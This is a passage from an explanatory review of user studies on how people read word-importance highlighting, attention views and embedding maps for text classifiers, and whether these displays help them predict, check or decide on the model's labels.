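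Each *f* is a curve that the fitting procedure bends only as far as the ratings support. A flat curve means the property makes no difference. The participant term accounts for personal habits, such as giving high ratings to everything, so that they aren't mistaken for effects of the words.

The difference between ratings of 1 and 2 may not mean the same to people as the difference between 6 and 7. The model therefore predicts a score on a continuous scale and estimates where each rating begins and ends. In the English study, a rating of 3 covered scores from 1.31 to 3.29, and a rating of 4 covered scores from 3.29 to 5.15.

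### Effects of length, order and sentiment

Colour had by far the largest effect, and darker words got higher ratings over almost the whole range of shades. The participants had understood the basic idea. But five other properties also changed their ratings:

- **Word length:** ratings rose up to about eight characters and then fell again.
- **Sentence length:** words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
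- **Rank:** a word got a lower rating when other words in the sentence were darker, even if its own colour was the same.
- **Order:** ratings rose gradually over the 150 sentences.
- **Sentiment:** strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than words close to neutral.

If a tool gave "not" and "boring" the same shade in "The plot was not boring", readers would probably rate "boring" as more important, because it is longer and has more sentiment of its own. They would then miss that "not" decided the label in the toy classifier.

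The order effect matters for people affected by a decision, because someone who receives an explanation of only one decision has to judge it without practice. Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants start with cautious ratings to leave room for more extreme sentences later, then adjust as they see more sentences. The ratings were still rising at the 150th sentence.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study in German, with 25 participants and 3,750 ratings, to see whether the effects depended on the language and the task. This time the colours supposedly came from a fact-checking model. Word length, sentence length and order again had effects, but rank did not. The analysis left out sentiment. The word's position, capitalisation and grammatical role had significant effects in German, though not in English.

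In the German results, a capital first letter added 0.41 to a word's score. Neighbouring ratings were between 1.3 and 2.1 apart on the same scale, so this increase was equivalent to about a quarter of a rating point. Writing the whole word in capitals added 1.91, or about one point, but this estimate is very imprecise (standard error 0.96).

Real importance scores aren't random, so a third study with 60 new participants took its colours from integrated gradients for a sentiment model. Word length and rank again affected ratings, and a word's frequency in the language did so for the first time. Order, sentence length and sentiment had no significant effect, though sentiment came close (*p* = 0.06). These null results are weaker evidence than the study's 9,000 ratings would suggest, because only a third of the ratings were for ordinary highlighting. The rest were for two other displays.

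### Neighbouring words

People read phrases as well as single words, and a highlight on one word can affect how they judge the next. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, using 150 Wikipedia sentences and a supposed fact-checking model. They analysed ratings from 64 participants who saw random colours and 36 who saw colours based on SHAP values.

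Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a company with headquarters "in New York since" its stock market listing. Suppose "York" is medium red and readers have to rate its importance. If "New" is darker, they tend to rate "York" higher than its own colour would suggest, an effect called assimilation. If "since" is the darker neighbour, they tend to rate "York" lower because it looks unimportant by comparison, an effect called contrast.

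With random colours, the word on the left produced assimilation when it formed a phrase with the rated word and the rated word had a medium shade. Two words counted as a phrase if they belonged to the same small grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often. Neighbours on either side produced contrast when they did not form a phrase with the rated word. Drawing on research in psychology, Jacovi and colleagues suggest that people take in a phrase as a whole, which pulls their judgements of its words together, but compare unrelated words more closely, which pushes the judgements apart. They did not test this explanation directly.

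A neighbour's colour probably affects how people read a word, but a designer can't yet predict in which direction. With SHAP values, the only significant effect came from the right-hand neighbour within a phrase, as when "York" affects the rating of "New". In the experiment with random colours, that was the only combination without a significant effect. The effect with SHAP values was assimilation for pale words and contrast for medium ones.

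Jacovi and colleagues also included most of the earlier properties in their analysis, so there are five experiments to compare. In the table, "yes" means a statistically significant effect with ordinary highlighting.

| Property | Schuff: English reviews, random colours | Schuff: German, random colours | Schuff: English reviews, integrated gradients | Jacovi: Wikipedia, random colours | Jacovi: Wikipedia, SHAP |
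|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50 | 25 | 60 | 64 | 36 |
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Order | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rank | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Capitalisation | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Sentiment | yes | not tested | no | not reported | not reported |
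| Word frequency | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Word position | no | yes | no | no | no |

Only word length had an effect in every experiment. Order had an effect in four out of five. Sentence length had an effect in the first two studies but not in three later ones. Jacovi and colleagues write that the effect of capitalisation also held for SHAP values, but they report *p* = 0.71. Since the texts, tasks and numbers of participants all differed, the rows with mixed results may reflect effects that occur only in some settings, or small effects that the smaller experiments missed.

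### Why people depart from the colours

The simplest explanation for the effect of word length is the size of the coloured area. Schuff and colleagues used letters of equal width, so an eight-letter word had twice as much red as a four-letter word. This doesn't explain why ratings fell again for longer words, which they leave largely unexplained.

The effects of rank and sentence length suggest that people compare shades within a sentence instead of judging each one against a fixed scale. A long sentence usually contains a wider range of shades, and Schuff and colleagues argue that this discourages very high ratings. Some participants described making such comparisons. One counted four shades in "Absolutely amazing job!" and gave "Absolutely" a 3 because it seemed to be the third darkest. When a review consisted only of the pale word "best", the same person thought a lone word ought to be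 important but gave it a 2 because its colour was so light. So people can switch between relative and absolute readings from one text to the next. Many tools rescale the colours to the darkest word in each text, which suits a relative reading but misleads anyone who reads the shades as absolute.

Some participants also seemed to replace the question they were asked with an easier one, which psychologists call attribute substitution. They had to judge what mattered to the model, but their answers partly reflected what would matter to them if they classified the sentence themselves. One participant could not see why a full stop would be important and gave it a 3, while noting that the AI had coloured it red. The effect of sentiment fits this explanation, although it was significant in only one of the two studies that tested it.

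Substitution is a particular problem for explanations that are faithful but not plausible. If a classifier relies on semicolons, a reader may discount a darkly highlighted semicolon and miss the fault it could have exposed.

Highlighting that doesn't show whether a word counted for or against the label leaves readers even more to guess. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, studied words for which this guess is difficult. In Amazon product reviews, "problems" is evidence for a positive review, because satisfied customers write things like "no more problems". "Fit" is evidence for a negative one, because people mostly mention fit when a part doesn't fit. Qu and colleagues chose words like these from simple classifiers that score each word separately, and showed them to 300 people without the surrounding text.

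Participants with no further help were right about whether a highlighted word counted as positive or negative 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word made their answers more accurate, but they did not find it significantly more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than having no help. Their opinions improved only when they could also see example reviews or typical phrases. Evidently, knowing which way a word counted did not show them why it should. A transformer can use the context of "problems", so its errors of this kind may be different, but readers still have to guess the direction if the colours don't show it.

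### Correcting the colours or replacing them with bars

If the distortions are predictable, a program could adjust the colours to cancel them. Schuff and colleagues tried this with the statistical model from their English study. For each word, the program computes

$$b = u(s_{\text{new}}, x) - u(s, x_{\text{ref}})$$

where *s* is the original colour, $s_{\text{new}}$ the adjusted one and *x* the properties of the word and its sentence. The function *u* gives the predicted score, and $x_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed set of properties that serves as a reference. If *b* is positive, readers will probably overrate the word, so the program makes it paler. If *b* is negative, the program makes it darker. Changing one word changes the ranks of the others, so the program goes through the sentence many times in ever smaller steps. In "many thanks 2scompany ...", it made "thanks" paler and the other parts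 darker.

In the published examples, this removed between 76% and 100% of the bias, but these percentages come from the same model that made the corrections. The results from the third study's 60 participants were much less convincing. The order effect disappeared, which Schuff and colleagues count as a success. However, ordinary highlighting had no significant order effect in that study either (*p* = 0.26), so there was little to correct. Word length still affected the ratings, though in a different way. Sentence length, sentiment and capitalisation had significant effects with the corrected colours but not with the ordinary ones. One possible reason is that the program corrected for habits that were weaker in the new group of readers than in the first.

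Even when correction works on average, it misleads readers who would have read the original colours accurately, because the corrected colours no longer correspond directly to the scores.

The other remedy was a bar chart. Each word gets a bar, separate from the text, on a scale fixed from 0 to 1, so a long word takes up no more of the chart than a short one. With bars, the effect of word length disappeared almost completely. This also supports the explanation based on coloured area, because if people had rated long words higher for their meaning, they should have done so with bars too.

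Rank and word frequency still had an effect with bars, although Schuff and colleagues had expected the fixed scale to remove the effect of rank too. Order and word position had significant effects with bars but not with ordinary highlighting. Bars are therefore a reasonable choice when word length is the main concern, although the medical readers in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) found them less useful than other displays.

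The form of the display affects judgements of images as well. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked people whether an importance map matched an object in a photograph. Their answers depended on whether the map was shown as a two-valued mask, contour lines or a continuous heat map. People were also more willing to accept a map that covered too much than one that covered too little. A vague map may therefore seem better to them than a precise map of the few details a model used.

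Neither of Schuff and colleagues' remedies addresses neighbouring words. Jacovi and colleagues question whether tools should highlight single words at all. Giving both words of "New York" the same colour would prevent a contrast between them, but the tool would need a rule for combining their scores.

### From ratings to understanding

All five experiments on text asked participants to rate single words, not to explain a label, predict one or decide whether to accept it. A shift of a quarter of a point in a rating could easily make no difference to such a decision, or it could matter when two words have similar scores. The task was also unlike ordinary reading. Schuff and colleagues' English sentences had at most 11 words, counting punctuation marks, and the question directed participants to one word. Someone looking at a long coloured review may notice only the two or three darkest words.

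Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether people could use highlighting to predict an output. Their 200 participants all had university degrees, and about a third reported a technical background. They saw curves with no real-world meaning, which a simulated AI sorted into two classes based on whether one stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. A heat map marked a stretch but did not show which shape mattered. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more curves.

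When the heat map marked the right stretch of the curve, people were correct 69% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the 51 people in this group, 23 were right at least 80% of the time, but many others did little better than chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the AI's rule. When asked about the rule, 23 of the 200 participants in the whole study described only the coloured areas and not the curve underneath, so they had not read the colours as information about the input.

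Other groups saw heat maps that were partly in the wrong place. With an overlap of 55%, accuracy fell to 52.5%, but 37% of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% for correct heat maps. Readers' belief that they understand a highlight is therefore poor evidence that they do.

These results may not carry over directly to text, because words have meanings that give readers more to work with than an abstract curve, and also more opportunity to substitute their own opinion. The study also had no group without a heat map, so it can't show how much the highlighting helped. Similar problems do seem to occur with images. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies, finds that importance maps on images encouraged people to misread which features mattered.

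### Reading embedding maps

Much less is known about how non-experts read embedding maps. *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts* (2017) noted that few studies had examined how people interpret these maps, and cited one in which experts judged map quality consistently while novices' judgements were more random. De Bodt and colleagues still described user studies as relatively rare in 2025, and called for larger ones in which participants have a specific question to answer. They also warn of the clustering illusion, a tendency to see groups in random patterns. A layout with no clusters may therefore look meaningful to an untrained reader.

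*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* finds that researchers commonly interpret the distances between clusters on maps that don't preserve them. This suggests that non-experts are likely to make the same mistake. Someone who has never heard of t-SNE or UMAP has even less reason to doubt those distances, since almost every other map they have used showed real ones.

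Such a misreading can have consequences outside research. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* describes a UMAP figure from a project to sequence the genomes of a million US volunteers. The figure coloured each person's dot by self-reported race and seemed to show well-defined groups. Critics objected because UMAP had produced the sharp separation and the figure included no warning about this. Showing how the dots move between repeated runs might make people more cautious, at least when the layout is unstable.

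## Whether the views help people judge a classifier's decisions

Someone can read the colours in "The plot was not boring" correctly and still not know whether to accept the classifier's label. Many researchers have tested whether highlighting helps people, but they have defined help differently. Some asked whether people like the display, while others measured whether people can predict the model's output, notice its errors or make better decisions.

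### Four outcomes and their measures

| Outcome | What participants do | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the display | Rate how helpful it was | Average rating |
| Predicting the model's output | Guess which label the model gave | Share of guesses that match the model's label |
| Spotting errors | Accept or reject the model's label | Share of wrong labels rejected, alongside the share of right labels accepted |
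| Deciding better | Choose the correct label with the model's help | Share of correct decisions, compared with people alone, the model alone, and people who see the label without the display |

A participant's answer can be correct about the text but wrong about what the model will predict. The toy classifier treats "not" as positive evidence, so it would probably label "The plot was not good" positive. A participant who answers "negative" has judged the review correctly but failed to predict the model's label. That participant may also rate the coloured text 5 out of 5.

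The evaluation in *InterroLang* (2023), a system that answers questions about a model in a dialogue, measured separately whether participants found the explanations helpful and whether they could predict the model's label. Participants marked each explanation they had used as helpful or not, and the helpfulness ratio was the share marked helpful. The prediction score was how often they guessed the label correctly. Only six people took part, and four of them were co-authors of the paper, so the method is more useful than the results.

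### Medical experts' ratings of attention

In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues come closest to addressing whether people like attention views. They built a browser extension for Epistemonikos, a database of medical research that many physicians use. They fine-tuned XLNet, a transformer, to sort articles by type of study, such as systematic review or randomised trial, and it achieved an average F1 score of 0.97 out of 1. The extension displayed the label, its probability and the article's abstract. Each word's score was its attention weight in the last layer, averaged over the heads.

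Five medical experts from different specialties each classified 200 abstracts. Three conditions marked words with more attention using a darker background, darker lettering or a longer bar underneath, and a fourth showed plain text. After each abstract, the experts rated how helpful the highlighted words and the probability were on a scale from 1 to 5.

The highlights got low ratings in the comparisons that Carvallo and colleagues describe, with averages from 2.03 to 2.58 for background colour and lettering, and from 1.57 to 1.75 for bars. The probability's average rating was above 4 for every type of article, whichever display accompanied it.

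These participants were domain experts, not lay readers. All 1,000 sets of ratings came from the same five people, so one person's taste could shift the averages considerably. The ratings measure only how helpful the experts found the display, and Carvallo and colleagues don't report how accurately the experts classified the abstracts. If XLNet was as accurate on these abstracts as in testing, its label and probability were nearly always enough to classify them correctly, so the highlights could do little to improve the experts' accuracy.

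The experts also rated their workload on a standard questionnaire, with scores up to 100. Background colour had the lowest score for mental demand, at 37.2, compared with 46.1 for plain text. Plain text had the lowest score for frustration, at 27.8, and bars had the highest, at 49.4. The standard deviations were between 16 and 31 points, so differences of this size among five people are weak evidence. In a second phase, the experts could choose a display or turn it off, but the paper doesn't report what they chose.

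The low ratings for bars do not necessarily contradict Schuff and colleagues' finding that bar charts almost remove the bias towards long words, because people can read a display more accurately and still dislike it. The physicians also saw a different display, with a bar under every word of an abstract instead of a separate chart for one short sentence. And if attention weights have little to do with the label, reading them more accurately is of little use.

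### Predicting the model's output

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict at least some of its labels. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The model was a recurrent network that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's labels and then guessed its labels for new sentences. Next, they studied the same examples with explanations and guessed again. The new sentences had no explanations, because explanations could have revealed the label. In the counterfactual test, participants saw a sentence with the model's label and guessed its label for a version in which a program had replaced some of the words. The model was wrong on half of the sentences, so participants couldn't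 do well just by judging the sentiment themselves.

Before seeing explanations, participants correctly guessed about 63% of the classifier's labels for text. None of the five kinds of explanation tested, which did not include attention, clearly improved this. LIME added 1.0 percentage points, and a combination of four methods did best, adding 3.8. The margins of error were 9 to 13 points either way, so a moderate benefit is still possible. LIME did help with a second model, adding 11.3 points. That model predicted people's income from a table of personal data.

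For example, the model labelled a test sentence about a "bittersweet" film positive, and according to one explanation, that word was enough for the label. The label became negative in a changed version that had "teary" instead of "bittersweet" and differed in two other words. Participants knew that "bittersweet" had mattered, but neither this kind of explanation nor a highlight shows what the model would do without the word.

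Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME had the highest average rating for text, 4.78, despite its negligible effect on accuracy. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted the model's outputs more accurately after explanations they had rated highly. For text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The physicians' ratings, low for attention and high for the probability, therefore don't establish whether either one helped them.

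Participants in that study said it was hard to remember what they had learned from the examples. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tried to make learning easier by mixing practice and test items and letting participants experiment with the model. Its main model was a BERT classifier that told genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with 89.8% accuracy. People are only about 60% accurate at this task, so they have few firm opinions of their own to confuse with the model's.

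Participants first guessed the model's label, then had three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident, without changing what the review said about the stay. They could see the effect of every edit. Some groups had highlighting during the 20 practice reviews, but nobody had it during the 10 test reviews. Each group had about 25 people.

| Explanation during practice | Model's labels guessed correctly | Drop in confidence, practice (points) | Drop in confidence, test (points) | Labels flipped, test |
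|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| Highlights from a linear imitation of BERT | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| The same, with lists of typical words | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 | 31.6% |

None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses. LIME didn't help with editing either, and integrated gradients helped only while participants could see the highlights. Over 40% of participants' edits were to the 20% of words with the highest scores, so the lack of improvement wasn't because they ignored the highlights.

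A much simpler model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT helped participants most. It gave each word a fixed score, and participants also saw lists of the 20 words most typical of each class. With these lists, their edits flipped 31.6% of the labels in the test, compared with 12.4% for people who had no explanation. The simpler model matched BERT's label on only 88.2% of reviews, but participants could apply what they learned from it to the next text. They still couldn't predict the label better, perhaps because that requires weighing all the words of a review together, while an edit can work by changing just one or two.

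Arora and colleagues did not test attention. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, did, with recurrent classifiers. The reader, who could be a person or a simple program, saw only a few words selected from the text and had to guess the classifier's label. The score is

$$\text{communication success} = \frac{\text{texts for which the reader's guess matches the classifier's label}}{\text{all texts}}$$

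Attention did better than gradients and erasure on this measure. But a list of words can let a reader guess the label without including the reason for it. If a classifier labels a review positive because of a semicolon, a list that includes "wonderful" still lets the reader guess correctly. Treviso and Martins treat communication success as a measure of plausibility, so their result doesn't conflict with the evidence against attention's faithfulness.

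Many newer studies of prediction don't involve people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that researchers have begun to use language models in place of human participants because studies with people are hard to scale up. It finds that these models can bypass the explanations. If a language model can work out the label from the text alone, its success doesn't show whether the explanation would help a person.

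### Spotting the model's errors

An explanation might still help people notice that a label is wrong, for example when the darkest word is irrelevant. Carton, Mei and Resnick tested this in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (2020), using comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Participants chose one of four ranges to estimate what share of readers would call a comment toxic. The researchers selected comments so that the model was wrong on about half of them, which meant that simply agreeing with it would not have been a good strategy.

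The highlights came from a different form of attention from the kind in a transformer. One recurrent network selected words from the comment, and a second made its prediction from only those words. The highlights therefore showed exactly which words the second network received, which is a stronger guarantee than BERT's attention weights can provide.

Seeing the highlights made no difference to people's accuracy. With 80 people in each group, those who saw only the model's prediction were right 52.5% of the time, compared with 52.4% for those who also saw the highlights. Both groups agreed with the model about equally often (53.5% and 53.3%). The highlights reduced the average time per comment from 11.9 to 10.0 seconds. Highlights from a plain list of toxic words, which ignored context, gave much the same results.

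When people saw the highlights without the prediction, the kind of error they made changed. They underestimated toxicity more often, in 35.3% of cases instead of 27.6%. The model tended to leave comments unmarked when it classified them as harmless, and participants may have taken the missing colour as a sign that a comment was harmless. This matters for anyone who shows highlights to moderators, because the change is not visible in the overall accuracy.

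Highlighting can also make a wrong label seem more correct. In *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023), people judged an image classifier's labels using a similar example image. For some wrong labels, marking the relevant part of the example raised the average correctness rating from 2.83 to 3.04. One picture of a pot pie, which the network labelled "lemon", also contained a lemon, and the marking made it clear that the network had responded to the lemon. People who then rated the label as more correct may have understood the model better, rather than trusted it blindly. The effect appeared only after the researchers divided the images into groups based on people's ratings, and the explanations did not use attention.

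Attention views did best in Seo and colleagues' comparison, where people found several times as many errors with such a view as without one. But the participants had an hour to look for faults in a generative model's ratings, which is quite different from deciding in ten seconds whether to accept one label.

### Deciding with the model's help

If the goal is better decisions, highlighting has to help people more than simpler aids do, such as showing the model's confidence. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison in experiments with 1,626 people. It also pointed out a weakness in earlier studies, where people had often decided better with explanations than without any help. The models in those studies were much more accurate than the people and would have done better still on their own, so an explanation could improve the results merely by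 persuading people to agree with the model.

They therefore chose reviews on which the model was about as accurate as people. The model, RoBERTa fine-tuned for sentiment, correctly labelled 42 of 50 beer reviews and 42 of 50 book reviews. The highlights came from LIME rather than from attention weights.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's label and confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding highlights for the predicted label gave 88%, not a significant change. The results for book reviews were similar. Highlights that one of the researchers picked by hand were no better than LIME's, so the quality of the highlights was probably not the main problem.

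The averages conceal two opposite effects. If the model is right on a share *a* of the texts, then

$$\text{accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)\,w$$

where *r* is the share of correct decisions when the model is right, and *w* the share when it is wrong. With *a* = 0.84, raising *r* by one percentage point adds 0.84 points to accuracy. Lowering *w* by 5.25 points takes the same amount away. A study that reports only overall accuracy could therefore miss a considerable increase in the number of errors people accept.

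Bansal and colleagues found this pattern for beer reviews, where highlights for the predicted label made people somewhat more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The pattern also appeared for law school admission questions, where the explanations were short written arguments. For book reviews, however, highlights improved decisions on the model's errors by about 5%. Most people classified those reviews correctly on their own, and the model's obvious mistakes may have made them wary.

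The researchers tried to reduce this overreliance by also highlighting evidence for the other label on texts where the model's confidence was low. Participants then agreed with the model less often on those texts, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Of those who saw the version with hand-picked phrases, 70% called the assistance useful for beer reviews, compared with 57% of those who saw only the model's confidence.

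Highlights can persuade people about as well as a statement of the model's accuracy. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan showed people hotel reviews that a simple linear classifier had labelled "genuine" or "deceptive". People accepted the label about as often when they also saw a heat map of important words as when they were told that the classifier was approximately 87% accurate. They still accepted correct labels more often than wrong ones, so they weren't simply following the model.

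### Deciding with attention highlights

Two experiments on decisions used attention from a transformer. In the first, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*) asked 480 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each person judged 20 reviews with the ten most important words highlighted, but without seeing the model's label. For some groups, a word's importance was the attention it received from [CLS] in BERT's last layer, averaged over 12 heads. For others, it came from LIME applied to BERT, or from a linear classifier that gives each word a fixed score.

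People were least accurate with attention, more accurate with LIME and most accurate with the linear classifier, and all these differences were statistically significant. Yet BERT was the more accurate model, at 90.9% compared with 86.3% for the linear classifier. A short tutorial with examples helped every group, but even the best results were only around 70%.

The methods differed in the colours they used as well as the words they highlighted. LIME and the linear classifier used red for words that suggested a fake review and green for words that suggested a genuine one. Attention weights have no sign, so their highlights were all blue. In another of Lai and colleagues' experiments, also with 480 people, everyone had the same tutorial and all the highlights came from the linear classifier. People who saw single-colour highlights did no better than people who saw none (*p* = 0.67), while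 red and green highlights raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%. Much of attention's disadvantage was therefore probably that its highlights didn't show whether a word suggested a fake or genuine review, rather than that it highlighted poorly chosen words.

Even the red and green highlights may not have taught people much about fake reviews. People can count the colours and go with the majority, which often matches the model's label. This would explain why also showing the label brought no significant further gain. In a smaller study with 16 engineering students, all 12 who saw example reviews were confused about why particular words were highlighted. The colour alone doesn't explain why "Chicago" was evidence of a fake. The reason is apparently that people who invent a hotel stay tend to name the city instead of specific places.

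The second experiment was more favourable. *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol* (Bhan, Achache and colleagues, 2023) introduced a score called CLS-A, which is again the last layer's attention from [CLS], averaged over heads. The model was DistilBERT. Participants sorted 100 short texts into two classes by pressing one of two keys, and their answers and reaction times were recorded. One task was about the sentiment of film reviews and the other two were about film genres. Words were shaded blue according to CLS-A, LIME, SHAP or random numbers.

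| Task | CLS-A | LIME | SHAP | Random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 10.52 s, 96.1% | 10.83 s, 96.4% | 10.74 s, 95.4% | 11.21 s, 95.2% |
| First genre task | 9.13 s, 80.9% | 8.72 s, 79.1% | 8.74 s, 80.4% | 8.79 s, 79.9% |
| Second genre task | 10.85 s, 85.9% | 11.25 s, 84.9% | 11.66 s, 80.0% | 12.28 s, 83.0% |

Participants were significantly faster with attention than with random colours, by 0.7 seconds in the sentiment task and 1.4 seconds in the second genre task. In the first genre task they were slightly slower, but not significantly. The differences in accuracy were small, between 0.9 and 2.9 percentage points.

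Bhan and colleagues conclude that CLS-A helps about as much as LIME and SHAP while needing much less computation. The evidence supports a narrower claim. The experiment can't show that attention highlights are better than none, because no group saw plain text and random colours may slow people down by drawing attention to the wrong words. It also used only texts that the model had classified correctly, so it doesn't show whether the colours would mislead people about misclassified ones. All participants worked at one data science consultancy. The methods section gives 50 participants for the first task and 25 for each of the others, but the results section gives twice as many.

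The two experiments may have produced different results because readers knew more about one task than the other. Most people know that "dull" is a criticism of a film, so a highlight only has to help them find the word, and any method that marks plausible words can do this. With fake reviews, readers had to learn how the model used each word, and they could not learn this from seeing "Chicago" highlighted in blue. Bhan and colleagues also removed the negative scores from LIME and SHAP to make them comparable with attention. This removed the direction of each word's effect, which had probably given LIME its advantage in the hotel study.

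Written explanations may help where highlights do not. In *BiasX* (2023), a study with over 450 participants, they helped content moderators recognise subtly toxic posts. The written arguments that Bansal and colleagues used for law school questions brought no such gain, so replacing highlights with text is not enough on its own.

### Experts and the misuse of explanations

Training in machine learning doesn't prevent people from trusting an explanation too much. Bansal and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, in which explanations misled data scientists into overtrusting models they were considering for deployment. The study's tools explained models of tabular data and did not show attention, but attention views may pose the same risk, since their main users are also developers and researchers.

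Experts may also feel that they understand a model better without being able to improve it. Nelen (2024), in *Developing a user-centered explainability tool to support the NLP Data Scientist*, built a tool for data scientists who work with language models. It showed the model's uncertainty, token importance scores and contrastive explanations of why the model produced one output rather than another, but it did not show attention weights. The data scientists found that the tool fitted their work and helped them understand the model, but it did not give them what they needed to raise the model's accuracy or act on its errors.

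People without such training can sometimes improve a model if the task is simple enough. In *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020), crowdworkers helped repair text classifiers, although these were convolutional networks, not transformers. Each network computed 30 features from a text before choosing a label. For each feature, the workers saw a cloud of the phrases that activated it most and judged which class, if any, the phrases suggested. If their answer didn't match how the network used the feature, the researchers could switch it off and retrain the final layer.

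This improved classifiers that had learned from biased or otherwise unsuitable data. The word clouds came from relevance propagation, not attention. The workers only had to recognise that a group of phrases had nothing to do with, say, whether a restaurant review was positive. They didn't have to explain individual decisions or weigh one word against another. As with the word lists in Arora and colleagues' study, the useful information was about the model's general behaviour.

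### How rarely anyone tests attention views on people

Most work on attention views offers no evidence of this kind. Carvallo and colleagues note that tools such as BertViz and *AttentionViz* rarely come with a test of how attention displayed in a text affects people's perception of it. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed research from January 2020 to early 2024 on attention-based models, mainly ones that combine several kinds of input, such as text and images. It found that attention was the most common basis for explanations, but that their evaluation was largely unsystematic. Only a minority of papers on explanation methods in general test them with users, according to earlier reviews cited by Nelen.

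Developers can have practical reasons to show attention anyway. *RECAST* (2021) is a tool that explains to ordinary users why a classifier labels a text toxic. Its developers called attention a "rough and weak proxy" for explanation and compared it with gradients and human annotations before using it. Gradients took 1.88 seconds per explanation, too long for feedback while someone is typing, but attention took about a tenth of a second.

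None of the experiments described here tested whether an embedding map helps people judge a classifier's decisions. The user study of outliers that Jeon and colleagues cite tested how well people read the data, and the focus group for T3-Vis gave only opinions. A direct test could use the same measures as the studies of highlighting. Participants would see a new text's dot among labelled ones, guess the model's label and decide whether to accept it. A control group would do the same with only the text and the model's confidence.

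## Tools that teach non-experts how transformers work

To use a tool such as BertViz or Dodrio, someone must already know what an attention head is. A few research groups have redesigned attention views to teach this to beginners and have tested what people learn from them. The redesigned views show how transformers work in general, but there is only weak evidence that people who learn this will also understand why a classifier rejected a particular text.

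### The design of Transformer Explainer

Transformer Explainer is a web page that runs GPT-2 in the user's browser. A learner types the start of a sentence and presses a button, and the model adds the next token. Coloured bands run from the input tokens through the model to a list of possible next tokens. The bands split into queries, keys and values, and join again after the attention step. A band's width shows how many numbers the representation has at that point, so the band widens in the feed-forward step.

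The page shows only one head in one layer at a time, with the other heads stacked behind it. Clicking on the attention step opens an animation of the calculation, which starts with the grid of dot products, then scales them, masks later tokens and applies the softmax. Learners can point at any cell to see its value. They can also adjust the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of the next token more or less predictable. Twenty cards explain the model step by step, and each highlights the part of the screen it describes.

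Transformer Explainer is designed differently from expert tools, which Cho and colleagues say are not intended for non-experts. BertViz can display every head at once, but one is enough for a beginner because every head does the same calculation. Transformer Explainer also reduces residual connections to thin lines, since instructors warned that such details would overwhelm beginners. This is sensible for a first lesson, but residual connections are one reason a word can affect a label without receiving much attention, so a learner who skips them may trust an attention view too much.

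### What its users learned

In an early test, 145 people tried both the tool and a blog post, and 74% preferred the tool. Participants also rated it higher on most questions about usability. Some found it hard to get started, so Cho and colleagues added the cards. The later test measured how much people learned.

For the later study, Cho and colleagues recruited people online who reported knowing little about generative AI and wanted to learn. They randomly assigned participants to study with the tool, with a well-known blog post about GPT-2, or with a popular video series. Participants could study for up to 45 minutes and then took a seven-question multiple-choice quiz without access to the material. The final sample had 90 people, 30 in each group.

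People who had used the tool answered 73.3% of the questions correctly (about five out of seven), significantly more than either of the other groups (*p* = 0.021 for each comparison). On the two questions about attention, their advantage was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.056 for each comparison).

These tests were one-sided, meaning they could detect only an advantage for the tool. Two-sided tests would roughly double the *p*-values, to about 0.04 for the whole quiz and 0.11 for attention. The overall result would still narrowly meet the usual threshold of 0.05, but the evidence that the tool teaches attention better than a blog post or video would be weak.

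Cho and colleagues excluded 38 of the original 128 participants for failing simple questions about the material, rushing the quiz or spending too little time studying. This makes sense for measuring what motivated learners can gain, but the exclusions came after people had used their assigned material, so the three groups may have lost different kinds of people. The participants were also not entirely typical of the public, since 30% had a background in computer science or information technology.

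The video's viewers rated their own understanding about as high as the tool's users did, but their quiz scores were as low as the blog readers'. Cho and colleagues suggest this is illusory understanding, in which a smooth explanation makes people feel they understand the material without helping them recall it. One viewer rated their understanding 4 out of 5, then admitted to not remembering the details when the quiz came.

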